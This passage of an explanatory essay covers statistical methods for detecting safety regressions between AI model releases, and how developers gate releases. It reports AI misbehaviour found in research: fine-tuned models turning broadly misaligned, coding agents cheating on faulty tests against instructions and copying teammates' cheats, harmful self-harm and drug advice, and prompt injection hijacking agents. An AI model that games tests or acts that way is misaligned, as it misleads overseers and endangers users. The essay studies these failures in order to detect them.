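In the earlier example with 100 prompts, the new model alone failed on 12 and the old model alone failed on 4. The money would end at 1.5¹² × 0.5⁴ ≈ 8.1, below the 20 needed for an alert. With a split of 13 to 3, it would end at 24.3 and trigger one. The 12 to 4 split could also trigger an alert if most of the new model's failures came first, because the money could pass 20 before falling back.

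Being able to look at any time somewhat reduces the test's power. Five failures in a row by only the new model would be enough for an ordinary one-sided test (p = 0.031), but the betting test needs eight. To monitor 20 dimensions with a 5% chance of any false alarm, the developer can use a Bonferroni correction, which raises the limit from 20 to 400. An alert on any one dimension then takes fifteen such failures in a row.

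The betting test also reacts slowly to a problem that starts late. If each model has been the only one to fail on 50 prompts, the money has shrunk to less than a millionth of the original stake, and it would take 43 more failures in a row by the new model alone to reach 20 times that stake. Smaller bets reduce the delay. The developer can also restart the test regularly, or use a chart such as CUSUM, which keeps a long good record from delaying the alarm when a model later gets worse. The developer then controls the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues for methods of this kind to detect abrupt shifts in the safety and refusal behaviour of deployed models.

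### Sequential tests for language models

Much of the work on sequential tests for language models aims to save money, because a test that can stop early needs fewer responses or fewer human graders. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses confidence sequences, which are confidence intervals that remain valid however often the evaluator checks the results. The evaluator can therefore stop asking questions as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

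Zhou and colleagues' method tests whether an update has improved accuracy, worsened it or kept it within a tolerance. It limits the chance of a wrong decision no matter when the developer stops testing. A judge model grades every response, and humans check selected ones to correct its errors. On two sets of real questions and in simulations, the method needed fewer human labels than the alternatives.

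The usual way to save labels is to send humans mainly the prompts on which the judge is unsure. Zhou and colleagues found that with this approach, the number of labels needed went up as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. If the judge is 99% sure that only the new model answered correctly, humans rarely check that prompt, but finding a single mistake there would change the estimate so much that the test can only place very small bets. Zhou and colleagues instead check a prompt more often when a mistake on it could change the estimate more. They measured accuracy, not safety, but safety judges also grade many responses with high confidence, so the same problem could arise there.

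*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a method that saves labels by ignoring inputs on which the old and new models give the same answer. If the models disagree on only 1% of inputs, the new one can't be more than one percentage point less accurate, and establishing that limit requires no labels. The method can return "safe within the tolerance" or "regression" at any time, give separate verdicts for parts of the traffic, and share one 5% error budget across a series of updates. Balachandran tested it on more than 14,000 replayed streams of data from 785 pairs of models, including 70 pairs of small fine-tuned language models. It detected 98.6% of the regressions with no false alarms, and 56% of the harmless updates needed no labels.

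Those tasks had a fixed set of possible answers. Two chatbots almost never write exactly the same reply, so a developer has to grade the replies to tell whether they are equally safe. Balachandran excludes open-ended text graded by a judge from the method's guarantees. A developer can still run the simpler betting test on a judge model's pass-or-fail verdicts, but must then grade every response from both models. The test's 5% guarantee covers declines in the judge's scores, whether or not the judge is right about what is safe.

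## Whether safety dimensions can be scored independently

Most of the calculations so far assume that the dimensions are independent, which can mean three different things. A developer may score the dimensions with separate tests, each with its own prompts or grading instructions. The errors in the scores may be statistically independent, so that an unluckily low score on one dimension doesn't help predict the error on another. Or the behaviours may be causally separate, so that whatever makes the model worse at one doesn't affect the others.

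Separate tests don't guarantee that the scores are statistically or causally independent. Two thermometers in the same room give separate readings of one temperature, and if the same factory calibrated both badly, they will be wrong in the same direction.

Psychologists have long had to check whether tests of personality and ability measure distinct traits. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies their method to AI benchmarks. Scores on two mathematics tests should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and less strongly with scores on a history test (discriminant validity). If the mathematics scores correlate just as strongly with the history scores, the mathematics tests probably measure something more general than mathematics. A safety team could check whether, across many models, scores on two honesty tests correlate more strongly with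 each other than with scores for hate speech.

### One judge scoring many dimensions

The judge model in Anthropic's audit scores each session on several dozen dimensions, so a bad impression of a session may lower its scores on many of them at once. This is called the halo effect, and human examiners are prone to it too.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, tested five judge models for a tendency to give similar scores on every criterion. The judges scored creative writing that another AI model had altered slightly to exploit this tendency. Depending on the judge, the score rose by at least half a point for 19% to 38% of the altered texts, compared with 4% to 19% of unaltered texts. The effect was weaker on role-playing dialogues, where the judges assessed each criterion separately.

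*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the halo directly in a study of 12 judge models and 2,377 school essays. It calculated the correlation that remained between an essay's sub-scores after accounting for the essay's overall quality and the judge's severity. For six of the cheaper judges, the median correlation was 0.31 when they scored all five criteria in one request and 0.16 when they scored each criterion in a separate request. The correlation fell for five of the six. When the judges were compared with two trained human raters on the same essays, no judge showed a stronger halo than the more halo-prone human. Neither study used safety transcripts, so the effect in a safety audit could be larger or smaller.

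Scoring each dimension in a separate request is expensive, because an audit of 4,100 sessions on 40 dimensions would need 164,000 judgements instead of 4,100. It can also produce false positives. Li and colleagues gave judges role-playing dialogues with up to 20 known faults. Judges that assessed all the criteria together never found more than about 15. Judges that assessed one criterion at a time could find more, but they reported one or two faults even in dialogues that had none.

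Using a different judge for each dimension may help less than expected, because judges from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared a fast classifier called Jev with three language models on 5,003 judgements that humans had also made. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels, which would also make the judges agree.

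Judges are also less reliable on some subjects than others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe, and repeated this with translations into five languages. They measured how consistent each judge's verdicts were across languages, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is chance. Consistency on the safety question ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 for topics such as violence and crime, and from 0.09 to 0.58 for financial advice and similar topics, excluding one judge that gave the same verdict every time. This scale can understate consistency when nearly all the verdicts are the same, as they were for the advice topics.

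A judge's error doesn't distort a comparison between an old model and a new one if it shifts both models' scores equally, for example by marking every answer ten points too low. The comparison goes wrong when the new model differs in a way that affects its score but not its safety, such as writing in a colder tone, or when the judge changes. In Sunkavalli's data, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge would have lowered the same essays' scores by 133 points out of 1,000. A developer can avoid that error by having the new judge rescore the old model's answers.

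### What shared errors do to the tests

Pooling works because independent errors partly cancel out, and shared errors don't. Take again the 20 dimensions that each fall by one standard error. If the errors on every pair of dimensions have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the total is

√(k + k(k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of dimensions. With k = 20 and ρ = 0.5 it is √210, or about 14.5. The total fall of 20 is then only 1.4 times its own standard error, down from 4.5 when the errors were independent. The power of the pooled test drops from 99.8% to

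Φ(1.38 − 1.645) ≈ 40%

That figure assumes that the developer knows the correlation and allows for it. If the developer treats the errors as independent, the test raises far too many false alarms:

| Correlation between errors | Total fall, in its own standard errors | Power of a pooled test that allows for the correlation | False alarms from a pooled test that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 99.8% | 5% |
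| 0.1 | 2.6 | 84% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 65% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 40% | 31% |

Adding dimensions hardly helps, because the total fall can't exceed 1/√ρ times its own standard error, however many dimensions there are. For a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, that limit is 1.41 standard errors. Adding prompts reduces sampling error but not error from a biased judge.

Separate tests also lose power. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of the 20 tests raises an alert drops from 51% to about 27%, because the measured falls tend to be large or small together.

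Shared errors can make a decline in a single dimension easier to detect, though. The developer can subtract the average change on the other 19 dimensions from the change on that one, which removes most of the error they have in common. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, a fall of four standard errors on one dimension is 5.5 times the standard error of this difference, compared with 3.9 times if the errors were independent. This method can't detect a decline that affects all 20 dimensions equally, because the subtraction removes the decline too.

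The 0.5 is only an illustration. OpenAI uses different prompts for each content category, which should keep the correlation lower than in an audit that scores the same sessions on every dimension. A developer can estimate how much correlation comes from using the same sessions by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole sessions and checking which scores move together. Resampling won't reveal a judge's bias, which has to be measured with human graders, or at least with another judge that makes different mistakes.

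### Training on one bad behaviour can worsen many

Scores can also fall together because the behaviours have really worsened together. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on code with security flaws. When given prompts unrelated to programming, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated the eradication of humanity. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that fine-tuning did not have this effect when the code was secure, or when the training data presented insecure code as educational.

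Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, found the same thing in a model that handles images. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist answers. They asked it 250 questions about unrelated images and 150 text questions on general subjects. A judge model scored three answers to each question for misalignment, from 0 to 100, and they kept the worst of the three scores. The fine-tuned model averaged 70.7 on the image questions, compared with 1.4 for the original model, and 41.2 on the text questions.

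A version of the fine-tuning that trained fewer parameters produced a model that scored 39.1 on images and only 1.2 on text. A developer who tested that model only with text would have found almost nothing wrong. However, the paper reports the same 39.1, with the same margin of error, for a different experiment in which only 10% of the training data was harmful, so one of the two results may be a copying mistake.

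Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured how far the damage spreads. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets, such as insecure code or wrong financial advice, and scored the resulting 104 models on eight behaviours. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. Each change is a fraction of how much worse the model could have become:

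Δ = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

If a model's rate of misbehaviour rises from 20% to 60%, for example, Δ is 0.5. Each dataset also had control models trained on good answers, using the same prompts for 12 of the 13 datasets.

| Behaviour | Average Δ after training on bad answers | Average Δ for the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Hallucination | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | −0.01 |
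| Anti-human sentiment | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Abusive content | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Dangerous content | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Sycophancy | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear risks | 0.04 | −0.02 |

All eight behaviours got worse on average, and largely together. Domingues and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds combinations of measurements that vary together. One combination of all eight behaviours accounted for 77.5% of the variation. They also calculated the effective number of dimensions, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each combination's share of the variation. The result was 1.63, on a scale from 1, if all eight behaviours always changed in step, to 8, if they were unrelated.

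That number probably overstates how closely one model's behaviours change together from release to release. Fine-tuning affected some models much more than others, with an average Δ of 0.57 for Ministral 3 14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. A model that barely responds will show almost no change on any behaviour, which makes the behaviours look more closely linked. The analysis adjusted for differences between datasets but not between models.

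Separate scores still added information. Domingues and colleagues also gave every model the eight general questions that earlier studies had used to calculate a single misalignment rate. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception. Gemma 4 31B had an average Δ of only 0.08 but 0.43 on deception. It already gave deceptive answers to about 70% of those test questions before the fine-tuning, so the actual increase was about 12 percentage points.

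An alert on one behaviour is therefore a good reason to retest the others, including in other formats such as images. A developer who corrects only the behaviour that triggered the alert may leave a general problem in place.

### Shared causes inside the model

Some researchers have traced emergent misalignment to particular features in a model's internal activity. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature that controls it most strongly. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) adjusted single features, which made previously aligned models give misaligned responses up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal.

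Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. But general tests may miss misalignment that remains after such a repair. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments in which general tests no longer detected the misalignment after later harmless training, but the model still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original training data.

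Behaviours with a shared cause can still be partly separate. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment on Llama 3.3 70B. Fine-tuning on risky financial data raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then steered the model towards honesty by adjusting its internal activity as it wrote. Two versions of the method raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above the original 56.3%, but the misaligned rate fell only to 24.2% and 20.8%. A developer who used this method to clear an honesty alert would still have been left with more than half of the misaligned answers.

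Refusal has several parts, though it might seem like a single behaviour. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* found that one dominant direction in the internal activity of Llama 3 8B governs whether the model refuses. Smaller directions represent concepts such as role-playing and hypothetical stories, and some of them strengthen or weaken the dominant one.

### Refusing too much or too little

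Some scores tend to change in opposite directions. A model that refuses a larger share of harmful requests often also refuses more harmless ones that look similar, such as a novelist's question about poisons.

Suppose a model rates how suspicious each request looks and refuses anything above a cut-off. Harmless requests have an average rating of 0 and harmful ones an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. With the cut-off at 1, the model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. If training moves the cut-off to 1.5, it refuses 69% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones. The score for refusing harmful requests has worsened by 15 points and the score for accepting harmless ones has improved by 9, but the model is as good as before at telling the two apart.

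A developer who scores both harmful answers and wrong refusals can tell a shift in the model's refusal cut-off from a loss of judgement, in which the model refuses fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. But with a strict alert on each score, any large shift in either direction triggers one of them. The developer then has to decide how many wrong refusals to accept to prevent one harmful answer.

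A change in how often a model refuses can also move several safety scores together. Domingues and colleagues counted a refusal as a good answer for four of the behaviours they measured, including abusive and dangerous content, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on all four.

### Failures that appear only in combinations

A system can score well on each dimension separately and still fail on particular combinations of them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example, in which a classifier approves all Black men and white women and rejects all Black women and white men. If the four groups are the same size, the classifier approves half of each sex and half of each race, so checking sex and race separately reveals no disparity.

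The same can happen with safety scores. Suppose a model used to respond safely 90% of the time in every situation, and its successor has these rates:

| | Without tools | With tools | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversations | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Long conversations | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Average | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The scores for short conversations, long conversations, tool use and no tool use haven't changed, so none of them triggers an alert. But the model now fails twice as often in two of the four combinations of conversation length and tool use. Real gains and losses will rarely cancel exactly, but no alert will trigger if they cancel enough to keep each score within its limit.

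Some combinations involve other AI models. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested AI agents on programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and agents could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. They could instead submit honest code or report the fault. Working alone, agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time.

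Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's earlier code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

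Vaid concludes that testing agents in isolation misses this kind of failure, and a developer who had tested Luna only on its own would have recorded a low cheating rate. But a developer can reproduce the failure without a real team. Single agents with an empty file cheated in 30 of 68 cases when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so a developer could run a similar test by giving one agent a file that already contains a cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and it isn't known how readily agents copy other kinds of misconduct.

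### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argues more generally in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system, so engineers can't establish it by testing the parts. They can't determine whether a chemical plant is safe by examining one valve. Some accidents happen even though every part works as specified. The landing legs and software of the Mars Polar Lander each met their requirements, but NASA lost the lander in 1999. Most likely, the legs produced a signal as they unfolded that the software registered as touchdown, and the software shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air.

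An AI product is also a system made up of a model, its instructions and tools, the filters and monitors around it, and the people who use it. Scores for the model alone can make the product look safer than it is, as they would for Luna in a team. They can also make it look more dangerous than it is. GPT-5.5 Instant, for example, did much better on the biological tests when OpenAI tested it with its monitors.

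One reply to Leveson is to score combinations of dimensions too, but this requires many more tests. Twenty dimensions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A developer who tests the 20 dimensions and all 190 pairs at the 5% level can expect about ten false alarms per release. With a Bonferroni correction for all 210 tests, the chance of detecting a fall of three standard errors on a given test is 31%, compared with 58% when correcting for only 20 tests.

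Software testers have a partial solution called a covering array. Suppose a product has 20 settings that can each be on or off, such as web access or memory of past conversations. There are more than a million possible configurations, but eight well-chosen ones include every on/off combination of any two settings. If ordinary software always fails under a particular combination of two settings, running each configuration once will reveal the failure. A language model may fail only occasionally, so each configuration needs many prompts, and the developer needs further tests to find which settings caused a failure. The eight configurations may also miss a problem that requires a particular combination of three settings.

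A covering array also includes only the settings that the developer has listed. Leveson's own method starts from the accidents that a system must prevent and works back to the controls that should stop each one. For an AI agent, one such accident might be the permanent loss of a customer's files, and the controls might include an approval step, a monitor and a backup. The developer can test the whole product under conditions that could defeat those controls, such as an approval that arrives for the wrong file. The developer can then give the rate of file loss its own score and alert, even if several parts of the product contribute to the failure.

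## What developers do when one dimension gets worse

Developers rarely hold back a model because one ordinary safety score has fallen. In the system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025 and 2026, the companies usually respond to a decline by changing something around the model, such as its system prompt or filters, and then releasing it. The cards probably make this response look more common than it is, because a company that retrains a bad candidate rarely publishes a card for the version it rejected.

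### Claude Fable 5 and conversations about self-harm

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Like their 5.1 successors, they are one model with two levels of safeguards. On single messages about suicide and self-harm, both gave harmless responses more than 99% of the time, as earlier models had. They did worse in long conversations in which another Claude model played the user. Anthropic counted a conversation as a success only if the model behaved appropriately throughout:

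| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% (± 13) | not available |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 54% (± 14) | not available |

The API is the interface other companies use to build the model into their products. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, the system prompt adds safety instructions.

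Anthropic called Mythos 5's API result a regression from Mythos Preview. If the margins are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the 16-point fall has a p-value of about 0.10, so it would probably have gone unmarked under a rule like OpenAI's asterisk. But Anthropic's policy experts had also read the conversations and found that Mythos 5 more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin with a red marker, a kind of advice that clinicians dispute. It was also more likely to suggest a diagnosis, such as depression, that the user hadn't mentioned. It had improved in one respect, agreeing less readily with hopeless statements like "nothing will change".

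Before the release, Anthropic rewrote the claude.ai system prompt to address these faults. Fable 5 then scored 96% on claude.ai, up from 85% for Opus 4.8, but 58% on the API, down from 61%. Total failures would still have fallen if more than about a fifth of such conversations took place on claude.ai. A lower total doesn't help someone confiding in a companion app built on the API, but many companies write their own safety instructions, so 58% is probably closer to a worst case than to what their users get.

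The 96% may also be somewhat inflated. If Anthropic wrote the new instructions after reading the test conversations and then reran the same scenarios, the score partly reflects how well the instructions fit the test. The new prompt made the substitutes and the diagnoses less frequent, but only partly stopped the model from validating users' reluctance to seek professional help. It had less effect on responses that treated self-harm as an effective way to cope, and Anthropic said it would consider addressing these when training future models.

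The claude.ai prompt directs people with eating disorders to a working helpline. Without a similar instruction, the model on the API may still recommend one that has closed. Anthropic encouraged API developers to add comparable safeguards.

### The same faults in later releases

A mitigation that works can also make it easier for developers to leave a fault in the model. In the June card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, like Opus 4.8, gave specific advice on using illegal drugs when a user asked how to reduce the harm. Anthropic used the claude.ai prompt to tell Fable 5 to withhold doses and drug combinations, and said that training the model to make this distinction was a priority for future releases.

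In September, Fable 5.1 did worse on single harmful requests, mostly those about illegal substances, and Anthropic again said the system prompt substantially mitigated the problem. Three weeks later it released Claude Opus 5.5, which it had found slightly worse than Opus 5 on the same kind of test, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. The problem may be hard to train away without making the model useless to people who will take drugs anyway, but nothing in the release process forced Anthropic to fix it.

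The choice of baseline also mattered for Mythos 5.1. It cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Its overall result in the behavioural audit fell between those of Opus 5, the most recent release, and Mythos 5, the previous model in the same line. A gate on that result would have blocked or passed Mythos 5.1 depending on which of the two models Anthropic used as the baseline.

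The declines were larger in the long conversations. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the rate of appropriate responses on the API fell from 94% to 73% for biological weapons and from 96% to 73% for tracking and surveillance. On claude.ai, the biological-weapons score fell only from 92% to 89%. The tests did not include the monitors and filters that Anthropic runs in production, which it says also helped mitigate the declines.

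Anthropic also released Opus 5.5, which improved in conversations about biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion). Of the models Anthropic tested as agents, it refused the smallest share of malicious requests and helped most often with legitimate security work. Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025 even though it reportedly did worse than its predecessor on two automated safety measures.

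### What OpenAI changed after April 2025

Before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI's tests for hallucination and deception mostly tracked progress over time. A bad result could serve as an alert, but it didn't directly block a launch. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, weighing its testers' impressions along with the scores. It also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good.

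The rule can block a launch, but it sets no numerical threshold. Favourable user feedback, which had decided the April launch, is no longer enough. But OpenAI didn't specify in the announcement how serious a doubt has to be or who gives the approval, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has followed the rule. OpenAI later released GPT-5.5 Instant with two significant declines, and GPT-6 Astra even though it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Both decisions are compatible with the rule, because OpenAI had promised to weigh such problems, not to block every launch that had them.

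OpenAI also promised to let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch, and to explain known limitations even when an update was small. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. The second promise is easier to check because OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which collects its system cards, lists addenda for incremental updates, including one to GPT-6 Luna in October 2026.

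### Thresholds for the most serious risks

For catastrophic risks, developers have stricter rules, called frontier safety frameworks. The developer names dangerous capabilities in advance and decides what safeguards a model with each one will need. One threshold in Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is CB-1, which covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The next, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

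These thresholds measure how capable a model is against a fixed level, whereas alerts on ordinary safety scores compare each model's safety with the previous model's. A series of small capability increases therefore can't go unnoticed just because each new model becomes the next baseline. Good results on fraud or self-harm don't offset crossing a threshold.

When a model crosses a threshold, the developer usually still releases it but changes how. Fable 5 came with classifiers, which are separate, smaller models that screen conversations for dangerous topics in biology, chemistry and hacking. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Unlike the claude.ai system prompt, the classifiers also cover the API, so they apply to people who use the model through other companies' products.

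Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold still takes judgement. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. It was less cautious about its threshold for harmful manipulation. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored within the range for the second tier on a test of influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people. Those are fair criticisms, but a saturated test can't show that the model is below the threshold either. Under a cautious rule, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed the threshold until a better test showed otherwise.

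The same difficulty came up in November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos, the less restricted version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews the system card and quotes results from Anthropic's exercise for assessing biological risk. Of 16 participants working on a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report, with this model or earlier ones, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but asks what higher number would have put it above, and calls such assessments "a function of vibes".

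He disagrees with Anthropic about the threshold for automating AI research. METR, which tests AI models' capabilities, had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In the card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic had cited the lack of a sustained doubling as evidence that the model did not reach the threshold. If the two measures are comparable, METR's estimate neither shows that the pace has doubled nor rules it out. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof, as it did with the two release rules that Zhang and colleagues compared.

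METR also tested Mythos 5.2 itself before the release. METR (2026) found the model substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. METR worked without pay and approved the final text, but Anthropic could review and edit the draft. METR's later report on the pace of research drew on much more internal information than this test did.

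A developer can also change its own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updates the thresholds for automating AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. There are good reasons to revise a threshold as people learn more about the risk. But a limit is less binding than it looks if the company that has to obey it can also rewrite it, especially when a model is getting close to the limit.

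The clearest case of one risk area changing a release is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in spring 2026. According to Mowshowitz's earlier review, *Claude Mythos*, general access would have given attackers a large supply of unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were sufficient and gave only a handful of organisations access. Less than three months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 with the new classifiers. Anthropic reports its hacking tests separately from those under its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it seems to have withheld Mythos Preview based on judgement rather than a formal threshold. That decision was stricter than most of those based on formal thresholds.

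### Turning an alert into a decision

A developer that wants alerts to affect releases has to decide how severe a decline must be, whether a fix outside the model counts, who can override the rule, and what to publish.

The severity of the potential harm should determine how much an alert delays a release. Engineers might only need to record a lower score on gore, but have to rerun a larger test after a lower score on self-harm. A lower score on biological weapons might stop the release until someone shows that the complete product is still safe. Under such a rule, Fable 5.1's 21-point decline would have blocked its release until Anthropic had tested the model together with its filters, which might not have taken long.

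Most people use a model through a product with safeguards, so it is reasonable to count fixes made outside the model, but only where they operate. The claude.ai prompt supports releasing Fable 5 on claude.ai but does little to support releasing it on the API. Anthropic could have required API customers who serve people in distress to use similar instructions, or supplied the instructions by default, instead of encouraging those customers to write their own.

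Fixes have side effects too, so the developer needs to rerun the other tests after adding one. The claude.ai prompt had a small one. With it, Fable 5 refused 0.49% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.01% without it. The classifiers, which guard against misuse, caused a less obvious problem in Fable 5.1. They exposed some users to prompt injection, where text hidden in a web page or file is used to hijack an AI agent. When a classifier triggers, an older model takes over, and 21 of the 29 successful attacks in Anthropic's browser tests worked against that model. Another safeguard then stopped all of the browser attacks.

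Someone also has to be able to override a gate, because alerts and tests can be wrong. If the people responsible for the launch date can override it alone, the gate adds little. A company could require a written reason and agreement from a safety lead who doesn't report to them. Publishing the reason lets outsiders compare it with what happens later. Anthropic's cards are fairly good in this respect. Outsiders can see how long the drug advice problem has lasted only because Anthropic described it each time.

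### Discretion or binding gates

The self-harm test for Fable 5 illustrates why developers want discretion. Judging by its margins of error, the test probably had only about 50 conversations. Suppose a gate had required statistically significant evidence, at the one-sided 5% level, that Fable 5 was less than 5 points worse than Mythos Preview. Fable 5 would have needed about 81% to pass, 11 points more than Mythos Preview scored. A model exactly as safe as Mythos Preview would have had about a 13% chance of passing. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,200 conversations for this dimension alone. Blocking Fable 5 everywhere would also have left claude.ai users with models that handled these conversations worse.

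Discretion can also be stricter than a rule. A manager who trusted the testers could have blocked the GPT-4o update, even though no score would have. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, although apparently no threshold required it to.

The people with discretion over a release usually want to launch, as OpenAI's did in April 2025. After any decline, a developer can usually find a reason to go ahead. It can say that the drop may be within the noise, that the test prompts are harder than real use, that a filter catches most of the bad answers, or that the next model will be better. Each reason is sometimes true, so it is hard for a safety team to win the argument on any particular release. With a binding gate, the developer has that argument before anyone knows which model the gate will delay.

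Binding gates seem most justified for a few severe harms, where one failure could be disastrous and the developer can run a large test with an absolute limit. They work poorly for dozens of small, noisy dimensions, where a developer could instead allow one exception and block the next release if the same fault remains. Staff could still use their judgment about a first decline, which might be noise, but couldn't postpone the repair indefinitely.

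That rule would have blocked at least one of Anthropic's September releases on the API because of the advice on illegal drugs. This might seem excessive, given how strictly Anthropic grades these responses. If Anthropic thinks some of this advice is acceptable, it could change the grading and explain why, which would be more informative than reporting the same failure with each new model.

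## Whether separate alerts catch more failures

Separate alerts are better at catching a sharp fall in one dimension, while a pooled test is better at catching slight falls across many. Which rule catches more failures in practice depends on how real models fail, and only evidence from real releases can show that. A direct test would apply both rules to the same releases and count the confirmed failures each rule catches and misses, along with its false alarms.

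A fair comparison between separate alerts and a single overall alert requires identifying which releases really got worse without using the scores that trigger the alerts. If those scores also defined what counts as a failure, a rule could never miss one. Both rules also need the same false-alarm rate, because any rule catches more failures if it goes off more often.

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show how much the false-alarm rate matters. It compares two gates for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. With 200 test items per version, the simple gate released 29.3% of the versions that were 5 points worse and held up 17.9% of the unchanged ones. The more cautious gate released 22.2% of the worse versions but held up 23.8% of the unchanged ones, so it missed fewer failures mainly by sending more versions to human review.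 Both gates used a combined score, so the simulation doesn't compare separate alerts with an overall score.

No published study seems to have compared the two alert rules on AI systems. One obstacle is the small number of releases. Suppose one release in ten contains a confirmed failure, and only one of the two rules catches a third of those failures. A developer would need about 180 releases to collect six failures that only one rule caught. Even then, the same rule would have to catch all six for a two-sided test to reach the 5% level (p = 0.031).

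Researchers could get an answer sooner by creating failures themselves, for example by fine-tuning models to misbehave, as Domingues and colleagues did with 104 models. But the result would depend on the mix of narrow and broad failures they chose to create.

### The nearest evidence from AI systems

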